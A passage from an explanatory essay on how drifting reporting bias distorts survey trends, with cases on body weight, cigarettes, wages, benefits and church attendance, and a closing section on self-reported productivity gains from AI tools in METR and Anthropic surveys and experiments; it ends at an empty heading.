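The rotating design keeps the trend accurate as long as the effect of each interview is stable. If people overstate unemployment by 0.8 points in their first interview and are accurate afterwards, the monthly average is 0.1 points too high every month, and the error cancels in comparisons between months. If the first-interview error grows to 1.6 points, the average becomes 0.2 points too high, which adds an error of 0.1 points to the trend. In a panel where everyone starts at once, the error doesn't cancel even if the interview effect is stable, because all members move from their first interview to their second at the same time.

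To check for conditioning, researchers can draw a refreshment sample, a group of new people who answer the same questions in the same wave as the panel. A difference between the two groups could mean that earlier interviews changed the panel's answers, or that the panel has lost certain kinds of people. Okubo calculates how much the comparison can show about conditioning without assuming anything about who leaves. If 80 percent of a panel's members stay and their answers would follow a bell curve without conditioning, the possible average effect of conditioning spans 0.7 standard deviations. On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 1.4 points, more than most national averages change in decades.

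Researchers usually narrow the range by comparing only people who have stayed through the same number of interviews, which works if people drop out of the old and new groups for the same reasons. Without a refreshment sample, researchers have even less evidence. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, on a survey of Austrian voters, examines whether people who had completed more of the survey's 23 waves gave more careless or more extreme answers than recent recruits. But people who complete 23 questionnaires probably differed from the rest to begin with.

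Someone who only needs the national trend can avoid much of this by comparing the refreshment sample with the panel's first wave. Both groups were answering for the first time, so conditioning cannot explain a difference between them. The panel's later waves are still useful for studying how individuals change.

### A new question order

An earlier question can bring thoughts to mind that carry over into the next answer. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* calls this an assimilation effect when it makes the answers to neighbouring questions more alike. A contrast effect makes them more different. Either effect cancels out of a trend if the question order and the size of the carry-over stay the same.

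*The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) shows how much the order of questions can affect answers. In January 2008, a few months before the worst of the crisis, Gallup began asking about 1,000 Americans a day to place their lives on Cantril's ladder. For part of the period, interviewers asked about politics before the ladder, and in 2009 they put the political questions to a randomly chosen half of the sample. People who had just answered those questions rated their lives lower, and the difference was much larger than the fall in ratings during the crisis. Anyone who read the raw series without knowing that the questionnaire had changed would have mistaken this effect for a change in national happiness.

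Because Gallup assigned the questions at random, the two halves of the sample otherwise differed only by chance, so Deaton could attribute the gap to question order. Without such an experiment, researchers would see a jump in the series and have no way to explain it.

Asking political questions first in every wave doesn't fully solve the problem either, because how much they lower life satisfaction ratings probably depends on how people feel about politics, which changes with every election. Survey staff can protect the trend better by asking about life satisfaction before any topic likely to colour the answer.

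### From telephone to web

The University of Michigan's consumer survey, which produces a monthly index of how Americans feel about the economy, moved from telephone interviews to web questionnaires between April and July 2024. Such a switch can change both who answers and what they say, because some people who ignore unknown callers will fill in a web form, and some give gloomier answers online than they would to an interviewer. Later that year, the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi argued that web respondents gave lower ratings and that the switch had pushed the index down. The survey's staff maintained that the effect was small.

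The composition formula applies here too, with the two modes as the groups. Suppose telephone respondents always average 70 and web respondents always average 62, and the web's share of the sample rises by a quarter each month. The index falls by 2 points a month for four months and then levels off. Phasing in a new method avoids a sudden drop but produces a steady decline, which is harder to recognise as an artefact because it looks as if consumers were losing confidence.

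### Running both methods side by side

The months in which both methods are in use also provide the remedy. If staff assign people to the old or the new method at random, the difference between the two averages in the same month is the effect of the switch, including its effect on who responds. They can then add that difference to the old series:

adjusted old value = old value + (new-method average − old-method average during the overlap)

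In the example, they would subtract 8 points from every earlier month, and the false decline would disappear.

A short overlap may not measure the difference precisely enough. Suppose 1,000 people answer by each method and their life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated difference between the methods has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.18 points, and that error carries into every comparison of years before the switch with years after it. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than 12,000 people per method. Spreading the overlap over a year is easier to afford than surveying that many people in one month, and it also shows whether the difference varies with the season or the news.

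Adding one number to the old series assumes that the two methods differ by the same amount at every level. If the difference instead grows or shrinks with the level, the correction will be right for years that resemble the overlap and wrong for a deep recession. An overlap also can't remove drift that was already in the old series. If falling response rates had been distorting the telephone trend for twenty years, the adjusted series will have the same distortion.

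### What weighting can repair

Weighting makes respondents from underrepresented groups count for more. In the example at the start of this section, the group who rated their lives 8 made up 70 percent of second-wave respondents but only half of the population. Giving each of them a weight of 50 ÷ 70, or 0.71, and everyone else a weight of 50 ÷ 30, or 1.67, returns the average to 6.5 and removes the false rise.

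This works only if the survey records which group people belong to and staff know the groups' true sizes. Nobody has such counts for traits like cheerfulness or trust. Within each group, those who answer must also resemble those who don't. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that the methods it describes can fail if what people would answer affects whether they take part, as it may in political polls.

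Large errors can remain after weighting, as the vaccination surveys show. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still overstated vaccination by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the traits they could match to the Facebook survey's weights. This raised the poll's error by about a point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11. Most of the poll's advantage therefore came from something other than weighting, most likely how it recruited people.

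Weights can cause drift as well as remove it. If staff start weighting by education in the fifth wave, the average may jump. They can recalculate the earlier waves only if they asked about education from the start. The Facebook survey added that question in September 2020, five months after the survey began. Weighting each wave to that year's population keeps real changes in the mix, such as ageing, in the trend. Weighting every wave to the first year's population removes those changes. This helps show whether people of a given age have become happier, but it doesn't track the country's average.

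When the answer itself affects who responds, researchers need other information, such as the number of reminders each person needed. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2026), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, calculate the average answer of the people whom each additional request brings in, and use the pattern to estimate the answers of people who never reply. They tested this on a simulated version of a Norwegian pandemic survey for which official records gave the true averages. The respondents' averages were significantly wrong for all six variables, while the corrected estimates were consistent with the truth for five. The method assumes that reminders don't alter people's answers and that each group answers accurately on average, so it can't correct for lying.

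Researchers can also use an outside record of a past wave to correct later ones. Pollsters, for example, can compare an earlier survey with the election result that followed, estimate how much its respondents leaned towards one party, and subtract that lean from a later poll. This again assumes that the bias is constant, an assumption that *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) tests. The bias was roughly stable over at least three American election cycles, but a correction carried forward four years was still off by 1.7 points. One reason may be that a survey panel recruits a party's newest supporters last, so its lean changes whenever the makeup of the parties' voters changes.

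## Long-run self-reports checked against outside records

Pollsters can check their surveys against election results every few years, and for a few months in 2021 researchers could compare the vaccination surveys with an official count. Checks that run for decades are rarer because someone has to keep measuring the same quantity outside the survey. Such records exist for body weight, cigarettes, wages and government benefits. For working hours and church attendance, the closest substitute is a time diary, in which people report what they did the previous day, activity by activity.

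### Body weight in the United States

Staff of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) ask Americans at home how tall and heavy they are, then weigh and measure them a few weeks later. Researchers calculate body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, from both sets of figures. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese.

Hattori and Sturm (2013), in *The Obesity Epidemic and Changes in Self-Report Biases in BMI*, compared self-reported with measured data for 18,394 people from 1999 to 2008. Self-reports missed about one in every six or seven obese people, and the error showed no trend over time for any weight, age, sex or ethnic group. Flegal, Ogden and colleagues (2019), in *Comparisons of Self-Reported and Measured Height and Weight, BMI, and Obesity Prevalence*, extended the comparison to 2016. Self-reports put the obesity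 rate 3.1 percentage points too low for men and 4.2 points too low for women, again with no detectable change over time. The self-reported trend in obesity was therefore about right in direction and size, but its percentage growth rate was slightly too high because the understatement was roughly constant while obesity rose.

The errors in height and weight were less stable than the error in the obesity rate. Flegal and colleagues found that men and women increasingly overstated their height, and that obese men increasingly understated their weight, but these changes were too small to show up in the obesity figures.

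A comparison over a longer period explains why the American bias looks so steady. Stommel and Osier (2012), in *Temporal changes in bias of body mass index scores*, compared 1988–94 with 2005–08. The average understatement of BMI grew only from 0.56 to 0.64 units while the measured average rose from 26.4 to 28.4, so self-reports would show a rise of about 1.9 instead of 2. Heavier people understate their BMI more, and there were many more of them by 2005, which alone should have widened the gap considerably. But people of any given weight had also become more accurate, which limited the increase. Among those with a BMI between 30 and 35, the share whose self-reports put them in the right category rose from 60 to 69 percent.

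Stommel and Osier suspect that it had become easier to admit to being heavy. The share of overweight Americans who thought their weight was "about right" rose from 33 to 39 percent. Two opposite drifts nearly cancelled out, which a researcher in 1994 had no reason to expect.

### Body weight in Australia and Ireland

*Change in bias in self-reported body mass index in Australia* (Hayes, Clarke and Lung, 2011) used the same kind of data, from national surveys with more than 9,000 adults in each period, but found a very different result.

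| Average BMI | Men, measured | Men, reported | Women, measured | Women, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 26.77 | 25.59 | 25.76 | 24.36 |
| 2007–08 | 27.60 | 26.99 | 26.44 | 25.70 |
| Rise | 0.83 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 1.34 |

The understatement fell from 1.2 to 0.6 units for men and from 1.4 to 0.7 for women, so the reported rise was 1.7 times the true rise for men and twice the true rise for women. The measured obesity rate rose by about a third, from 18.7 to 24.8 percent, while the self-reported rate nearly doubled, from 11.1 to 21.4 percent.

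Hayes and colleagues had reason to expect the gap between self-reported and measured BMI to widen, but it halved. Heavier people understated their BMI more, as in the United States, and so did people who had finished school, and both groups had grown. Hayes and colleagues think Australians had become more aware of their height and weight after years of media coverage and a national campaign called "Measure Up". Units may also have played a part. Australia went metric in the 1970s, so more people in 1995 probably answered in feet and stones, which people round differently. Staff also measured people two to three weeks after asking them in 1995, but on the same day in 2007–08. Average weight hardly changes in three weeks, so this is unlikely to explain the halving.

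The drift had reversed by 2017–18, when the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) asked and measured again. Its *Self-reported height and weight* (2018) puts the understatement of BMI at 1.1 units for both sexes, though that figure is not weighted to match the population, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Between 2007–08 and 2017–18, the share of adults who were overweight or obese (a BMI of 25 or more) rose by 4.9 percentage points in the measured data and by 2.4 in the self-reports. People reported their weight about as accurately as before, but they exaggerated their height more. BMI divides weight by the square of height, so overstating height by 2 percent lowers BMI by 3.9 percent.

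So answers to the same question overstated the rise in one decade and understated it by half in the next. Someone who compared only 1995 with 2017–18 would find that the men's understatement had barely changed, and might mistake it for a constant bias.

In Ireland, self-reported obesity fell by 2.4 points between 1998 and 2007, while measured obesity rose by 3.2. *Temporal trends in misclassification patterns* gives the self-reported rates as 16.8 percent in 1998, 18.1 in 2002 and 14.4 in 2007, and the measured rates as 21.2, 26.0 and 24.4 percent. The reversal is not statistically significant because the samples were small. *Height and Weight Bias* reports that only 208 people in 1998 and 331 in 2002 gave both kinds of data. With 208 people, the margin of error on an obesity rate of 21 percent is nearly 6 points either way. The widening gap between the two rates (4.4 points, then 7.9, then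 10) is therefore a warning rather than a firm result.

Stommel and Osier mention that the understatement of BMI grew in Canada between the late 1980s and 2005 and stayed the same in Switzerland between 1977 and 2004. Counting these, the bias in answers to the same two simple questions was fairly stable in two countries, grew in two, and fell and then rose in one.

### Cigarettes

Governments tax cigarettes, so they know roughly how many are sold. Smokers usually report smoking fewer. In the best-known American check, Evridiki Hatziandreu and colleagues (1989) found that surveys from 1974 to 1985 accounted for a fairly steady share of sales, a little over 70 percent. A steady share means the bias is proportional, so the surveys would have measured the percentage decline in cigarette consumption correctly while undercounting the cigarettes by more than a quarter.

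Elsewhere, surveys captured a shrinking share of sales. In Canada, the gap between surveys and legal sales grew from 21 percent in 1965 to 31 percent in 1974. Dutch surveys matched sales in 1958 but fell short by 23 percent in 1972 and 32 percent in 1982. If Dutch sales had stayed flat for those 24 years, the surveys would have shown smoking falling by about a third.

Since then, smokers have had more reason to hide their habit, and fewer people answer surveys. Liber and Warner (2018), in *Has underreporting of cigarette consumption changed over time?*, note that falling response rates have led people to question whether American smoking is declining as steadily as surveys report. Recent evidence from England is reassuring. *Comparison of Trends in Self-reported Cigarette Consumption and Sales in England* compares a monthly survey with recorded sales from 2011 to 2018. Both show consumption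 down by almost a quarter, or more than 117 million cigarettes a month, and their short-term ups and downs match closely. Eight years is a short test, though, since the Dutch gap took 24 years to reach a third.

### Wages

The German Socio-Economic Panel, which has run since 1984, asks employees what they earned last month before tax, excluding holiday pay and other special payments. German employers must report wages to the social security system, and researchers can now link those records to the survey answers of people who agree. Caliendo, Huber and colleagues (2026) did this for nearly 18,000 people in *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages*. The records do not show exact wages above the ceiling on social security contributions. Below that ceiling, people reported €2,171 a month on average, about 7 percent less than the €2,342 in the records.

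Year-to-year changes were much closer, with the average person's reported wage rising by €113 a year and their recorded wage by €123. A proportional understatement of 7 percent would reduce a €123 rise to €114, so on average the bias in German wages is almost exactly proportional. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, also finds an average understatement of 7 percent and reports that comparisons for single years look very similar.

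In Caliendo and colleagues' data, however, the lowest-paid tenth overstated their wages by 36 percent and the highest-paid tenth understated theirs by 12 percent, so the survey makes wages look more equal than they are. If the number of very low-paid jobs changes, the average bias will change even if nobody answers differently. The typical error in a person's yearly wage change was also large, at €247, twice the average change. Researchers can therefore trust these answers for the average German wage but not for finding out whose wage rose.

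The early years also call for some caution, because only people still in the panel when it asked for permission, mostly between 2019 and 2021, could agree to the link. Evidence about answers in the 1980s therefore comes from people who kept answering for more than thirty years, and they may have been unusually careful from the start. Thurow also finds that the 74 percent who agreed differed from those who refused, for example by earning more.

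### Government benefits

American household surveys ask families how much they received from programmes such as cash welfare and food stamps. Bruce Meyer, Wallace Mok and James Sullivan (2015) compared the totals from several large surveys with government records of what agencies paid out. In recent years, some of the surveys had missed more than half of welfare dollars and nearly half of food stamp dollars, and the shortfall had generally grown over the decades.

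When a survey misses a growing share of benefits, it distorts poverty trends, because benefits make up so much of a poor family's income. Suppose a family earns $800 a month and receives $400 in benefits in both years. If the survey picks up 75 percent of the benefits in the first year and 50 percent in the second, the family's recorded income falls 9 percent, from $1,100 to $1,000, even though its actual income stayed the same. The growing shortfall also makes the benefits look less effective at lifting people over the poverty line.

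### Working hours and church attendance

A time diary still consists of people's own answers, so it isn't strictly an outside record. But respondents don't have to sum up a week or describe what they usually do, and those who stayed home on Sunday never have to tell an interviewer that they didn't go to church.

Church attendance is a clear case of a survey question giving the wrong trend. When American interviewers asked directly, the share of people who said they had attended in the past week hardly changed for three decades. Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson (1998) compared these answers with diaries and self-administered questionnaires, which gave rates about a third lower and showed a continuous decline since the 1960s. The direct question may have missed the decline because people who stopped attending still described themselves as churchgoers. The accuracy of the diaries could also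 have changed over time, but only a large change would make flat attendance look like a steady decline.

The dispute about working hours is harder to settle. John Robinson and Ann Bostrom (1994) found that Americans' estimates of their working week exceeded the hours in their diaries, by more in 1985 than in 1965. A rise in reported hours could therefore reflect growing exaggeration. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs objected that much of the apparent exaggeration among people who report very long weeks is random error, because people who happen to overestimate their hours land in the long-hours group and their diaries then look short. That objection applies strongly to comparisons between groups but less so to a growing gap in the average. The size of the drift is still uncertain because there are only a few diary surveys, each covering a single day per person.

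### What the stable cases have in common

| Series | Gap between answers and record | Direction | Growth rate | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, US, 1999–2016 | About 3 points (men) and 4 (women) throughout | Right | Slightly too high | About right |
| Average BMI, US, 1988–94 to 2005–08 | 0.56 units, then 0.64 | Right | About right | 4% too small |
| Average BMI, Australia, 1995 to 2007–08 | 1.2 units, then 0.6 (men); 1.4, then 0.7 (women) | Right | About double | 1.7 times too large (men), 2 times (women) |
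| Overweight and obesity, Australia, 2007–08 to 2017–18 | 5.7 points, then 8.2 | Right | About half | About half |
| Obesity, Ireland, 1998 to 2007 | 4.4 points, then 10 | Wrong, but within sampling noise | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cigarettes, England, 2011–2018 | No sign of change | Right | Right | About right |
| Wages, Germany, 1984–2021 | About 7% | Right | About right | 8% too small |
| Benefits, US, recent decades | Growing | Can be wrong | Too low | Too small |
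| Church attendance, US, 1960s to 1990s | Growing | Flat instead of falling | Wrong | Wrong |

The surveys usually got the direction of change right, but the cases differed in other ways. The subject of the question might explain these differences. Employees can look at a payslip and are asked about only one month, whereas a family's benefits may come from several programmes and go to different members, so they are harder to recall. Attitudes and publicity might also have affected answers, since Americans approve of churchgoing and look down on welfare, and Australians heard a great deal about obesity between 1995 and 2008.

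These are inferences from nine series, and the same series include counterexamples. Smoking has presumably become less respectable in England, yet the survey's estimates kept pace with sales. People in five countries answered the same questions about height and weight, and their errors followed three different patterns. The subject of a question therefore doesn't predict whether its bias will drift. Changes in approval or publicity are a reason to suspect drift, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. The cases are also a skewed sample, because records exist mainly for things that governments tax, pay for or weigh, and there is no comparable check on happiness.

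The evidence that a change of method distorts a trend is firmer. Until 1996 the National Health Interview Survey, another large American survey, let one adult answer for others in the household. Reither and Utz (2009), in *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey*, found that about 31 percent of the answers from 1976 to 1996 came from someone else. In the late 1970s it made little difference who answered, but by 1996 the average BMI was 25.3 when another person answered and 26.0 when people answered for themselves. Average BMI jumped when the survey ended the practice in 1997, but it rose smoothly among people who answered for themselves. With three in ten answers 0.7 units too low, dropping them would immediately raise the average by about 0.2 units.

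### Correcting with a measured subsample

When weighing everyone in a survey costs too much, researchers can weigh some of the participants and use them to correct the rest. The people with both self-reported and measured weights are called a validation subsample. Researchers use their data to fit an equation that predicts the reporting error from information collected on everyone, then subtract the predicted error from each self-reported weight.

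Hayes and colleagues did this with the 2007–08 data. Their equation for weight, in kilograms, is

predicted error = −0.343 − 0.0152 × age − 0.297 (if female)

and for the height of women up to the age of 60, in metres,

predicted error = −0.292 + 0.176 × reported height + 0.00023 × age

A 50-year-old woman who says she is 165 cm tall and weighs 68 kilos has a BMI of just under 25, which is in the normal range. The equations predict that she has understated her weight by 1.4 kilos and overstated her height by 1 cm. At 69.4 kilos and 164 cm, her BMI is 25.8, which is overweight.

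The correction works well for the population. It raises men's estimated obesity rate from 22.5 percent to 26.3 percent, close to the measured 26.4 percent, although Hayes and colleagues could test it only on the people they had used to fit it. It helps much less with classifying individuals, reducing the share of people in the wrong BMI category only from 19 percent to 16.6 percent, because the equation corrects for the typical error for a person's age, sex and height but not for that person's own error.

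A correction equation estimated in one year does not fix the trend if researchers apply it to a year when the bias was different. In 1995, Australian women reported an average BMI of 24.36. The 2007–08 equation raises this by roughly 0.74 to 25.1, still well below the measured 25.76. Because the equation adds roughly the same amount in both years, it improves the estimated levels but leaves the rise at about 1.34 units, the same as the uncorrected rise and twice the true one.

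With measurements from two years, researchers can estimate how much the bias changed between them and adjust the years in between, if they assume the change was gradual. Extrapolating the change past the last measurement is riskier. If Australian women's understatement had kept shrinking at its 1995 to 2007–08 pace, it would have been about 0.2 units by 2017–18, but it was 1.1. A researcher in 2008 would have done better to follow Rambachan and Roth and allow for the bias to change by as much again in either direction.

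A correction equation can also fail when it is applied to another survey from the same year. Many researchers have used NHANES to correct American surveys that ask for height and weight but don't measure them. Flegal and colleagues found that women's self-reported obesity rate was 5.7 points lower in a large telephone survey than in the NHANES interviews, which were already 4.2 points below the measurements. A correction built on NHANES would therefore close less than half of the telephone survey's total gap of about 10 points. One possible reason for the difference between the surveys is that people in NHANES know they will be weighed.

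The remedy is to measure a small subsample in every wave. In Hayes and colleagues' data, the average gap between self-reported and measured values for about 4,600 men has a standard error of 0.03 units. With 1,000 men measured per wave, the 95 percent margin of error on a change in the gap between two waves would be about 0.18 units, small enough to detect the Australian drift of 0.6 easily.

For some subjects no accurate measurement exists even for a subsample. Hair and urine tests for drugs, for example, also make mistakes. Biemer and Witt (1997), in *Repeated measures estimation of measurement bias for self-reported drug use*, describe a method that instead uses two imperfect measurements of the same people. It needs two groups with different rates of drug use but the same chances of a false yes and a false no. Two yes-or-no measurements give three independent proportions in each group,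 which is enough to solve for the six unknowns: the true rate in each group and the two error rates of each measurement. This works only if the two measurements err independently, which is a demanding assumption for drug use because someone who lies the first time will probably lie again. If stigma differs between the groups, the assumption of equal error rates fails as well. To study a trend, researchers would have to repeat the procedure in every wave.

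### When the record drifts

Records can also change because the rules and procedures for keeping them change. German employers did not have to report very small jobs before 1999. Until 2013 they generally included bonuses in the wages they reported, and since then they have mostly recorded them separately. The survey question excludes bonuses, so a comparison that ignores this change could make employees' answers seem more accurate from 2013 when only the employers' reporting had changed. Recorded cigarette sales omit smuggled tobacco, so if smokers turn to it after a tax rise, recorded sales will fall faster than smoking.

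Linking survey answers to records can also introduce errors. Thurow cites research on Swedish and British data that judged the survey answers more reliable than the records. In the Swedish data, some people had apparently been matched to the wrong record. An experiment's benchmark can become unreliable too, as happened in one on AI tools.

Measured height and weight can also give a biased trend, because the ABS notes that fewer Australians now agree to be measured. If heavier people increasingly refuse, measured obesity will rise more slowly than actual obesity, and self-reports that tracked the actual trend would appear to overstate the increase.

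## A current case: self-reported gains from AI tools

Programmers who say that AI makes them twice as productive have to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. Forecasters still use such estimates, because better AI will arrive sooner if AI speeds up AI researchers enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that better AI would probably arrive much sooner if one such estimate, from staff at the AI company Anthropic, were accurate, but also says the figure's meaning is unclear.

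One of the more detailed surveys comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people produced). For example, a researcher can now use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days. That is a large gain in speed, but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

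The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR also asked one of those questions about other years, and the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. This trend comes from a single survey wave, in which respondents recalled the 2025 figure and forecast the 2027 one.

Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers, and METR was surprised that they didn't. The highest of the three medians is 1.43 times the lowest, nearly as large as the reported rise from 2025 to 2026, which was a factor of 1.54 (2 ÷ 1.3). Changing the question wording between waves could by itself produce a false trend of about the same size.

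The sample is also unusual. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, though its own staff and their contacts replied far more often. METR paid about 70 percent of the participants, and it warns that people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish the questionnaire.

### The overstatement in 2025

An earlier METR experiment showed how wrong such estimates can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

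That is a gap of about 40 percentage points. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent. The developers were usually right about which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

To compare this with the survey, we can convert the percentages to speed multipliers. Taking 20 percent less time means working 1.25 times as fast, and taking 19 percent longer means working 0.84 times as fast. The developers therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, or between 1.3 and 1.7 given the experiment's margin of error. This estimate comes from expert developers working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models.

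### The experiment became unreliable too

METR tried to repeat the measurement in a larger experiment that began in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

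In its February update, METR (2026) calls these results an unreliable signal. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

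Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for 40 percent of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 percent, but if the developer withholds from the experiment every task that AI speeds up, the experiment will show no saving. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, developers have reason to withhold more of them, so the experiment's error grows. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low.

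Even so, the results for the returning developers are some evidence of the direction of change. They went from 0.84 times their normal speed to 1.22 times, a 1.45-fold improvement, close to the 1.54 in the survey. The match may be partly luck, because the earlier figure covers all 16 developers and the later one only 10 of them, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

### Anthropic's year-on-year rise

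In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about Claude, its AI model. On average, they said Claude made them 50 percent more productive, compared with 20 percent a year earlier. The company describes this as a two- to threefold increase.

No one measured the earlier figure at the time. In Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, staff rate how AI affected their productivity "12 months ago" and then, eight questions later, how it affects them now. Prati and Senik recommend asking about the present first. The question about the past also covers "Claude/other AI tools", while the one about the present covers only Claude, so the survey understates the rise if staff also gained from other tools in 2025. Anyone who had joined the company within the year would also have been recalling a different job.

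Staff answered in bands, and about 14 percent chose the highest, "more than 100 percent". Counting that band as 200 percent rather than 110 percent raises the average by almost 13 points, so the size of the current gain depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated because they gave their names before answering, and that memory may have distorted the earlier figure.

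The size of the rise depends on how it is expressed. The gain went from 20 to 50 percent, which is 2.5 times as much, but productivity relative to working without AI (the multiplier) went from 1.2 to 1.5, a rise by a factor of only 1.25. In METR's survey, the gain more than tripled, from 30 to 100 percent, while the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.54. The multiplier is the safer measure, because a small error in an early gain of 20 or 30 percent greatly changes the ratio between the two gains.

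Anthropic has published more staff estimates since then, but they don't form a consistent series.

| Period | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 132 staff, recalling it a year later | Productivity with Claude or other AI tools | 1.2 times |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | Productivity with Claude | 1.5 times |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times |
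| March 2026 | 130 staff | Output with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |

The perceived productivity multiplier seems to have risen from 1.5 to 4 in seven months, but the sample, the question and the model all changed. For early 2026, the Opus 4.6 system card (a report that accompanies a new model) reports an average gain of 152 percent, with individual answers from 30 to 700 percent. Without the highest answer, the average for the other 15 people would have been about 115 percent. In a review of Anthropic's risk report from that period, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

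The Mythos Preview system card also shows how a change in procedure can affect the results. Anthropic asked 18 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and one said it already could. After the previous release, the numbers had gone down when Anthropic followed up with a clarifying conversation. This time it skipped that step, so a rise between the two rounds would be weak evidence that the model had improved.

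Anthropic does not treat the fourfold figure as a measure of progress. It estimates that AI research as a whole moved less than twice as fast, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. According to The Decoder (2026), Anthropic also believes the true gain in output is somewhat less than fourfold, citing METR's work on overestimation. Anthropic's June 2026 system card mentions "direct productivity estimates" without publishing them, and the public series ends there. Its September *System Card* (2026) reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, but the company withheld many of the indicators behind that judgement.

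### How much the overstatement would have to grow

If METR's respondents overstate their multiplier by the same factor in both years, the bias is proportional and the growth from 1.3 to 2 is right. For the rise to disappear, the overstatement must have grown by 2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.54 times. Starting from the factor of 1.5 in the 2025 experiment, these are some of the possibilities:

| Overstatement in March 2025 | Overstatement in March 2026 | True multiplier, 2025 | True multiplier, 2026 | True growth |
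|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The rise would disappear only if people reported more than twice their true multiplier in 2026. That error would be much larger than the one METR found in 2025, when the developers were wrong about whether AI helped them. Anthropic's rise is less robust, since it would disappear if the overstatement grew by a factor of 1.25.

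The bounded-drift approach described earlier needs a believable limit on how much the overstatement can change. If the overstatement can change by a factor of up to 1.25 in either direction, the true improvement among METR's respondents was by a factor of between 1.23 and 1.92. But there is little basis for choosing that limit. METR knows of only one study that collected both estimates and experimental results from the same people, its own from 2025, and a single measurement of the bias can't show how fast it changes.

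Recall error seems to be a smaller problem than it might have been. The 1.3 multiplier that people remembered in 2026 is close to the 2025 estimates from developers in the experiment, which were equivalent to 1.32 beforehand and 1.25 afterward. This is only a rough check, because the two groups were different people and the developers estimated time instead of value. The agreement also doesn't show that either group's perceptions were accurate, since the multiplier measured in the experiment was 0.84.

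### What could have moved the overstatement

A question about working without AI resembles a fixed-base question, because people compare the present with a time that gets further away. METR's respondents had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months. As their memory of unaided work fades, they may increasingly exaggerate how slow it was.

Respondents may also really become slower without AI. Several people at Anthropic worried that they were losing skills they no longer practised. Suppose a task takes 5 hours with AI in both 2025 and 2026, but doing it by hand would take 10 hours in 2025 and 12 in 2026 because the developer is out of practice. The multiplier rises from 2 to 2.4 although the developer produces no more than before. A forecaster would be wrong to read this rise as faster progress, even though the developer reported it correctly.

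Another cause is the choice of tasks. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week's work, the academic's overall speedup is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. If the academic spends a fifth of the week on websites the following year, the speedup rises to 6.8 times, even if the AI hasn't improved. Staff at Anthropic said that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. The value question is supposed to remove this effect, but METR admits that people find value harder to judge, and some may have answered about speed anyway.

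Publicity about the 2025 experiment probably works in the opposite direction. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier error, they may have corrected or overcorrected their estimates, or AI may help less with the work they do. If more people learn about the error each year and lower their answers, the reported trend will be too flat.

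People may also infer the past instead of remembering it. Those who know from the news that AI models improved between 2025 and 2026 might conclude that their own gains must have grown too. Ross's students did something similar when they assumed that their study skills course had worked. METR's data checks could add a slight bias in the same direction, because they count a reported decline since 2025 as a possible sign of careless answering. But this was one of many flags, and METR removed only 10 of 359 responses, so it can hardly have moved the median.

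Changes in the sample can't explain the rise from 1.3 to 2, because the same people gave both answers. But these respondents may not be typical. Someone who tried AI in 2025 and gave up on it would have had little reason to answer a questionnaire about it in 2026, so the sample probably contains too many people whose gains grew.

### Direction, growth rate and level

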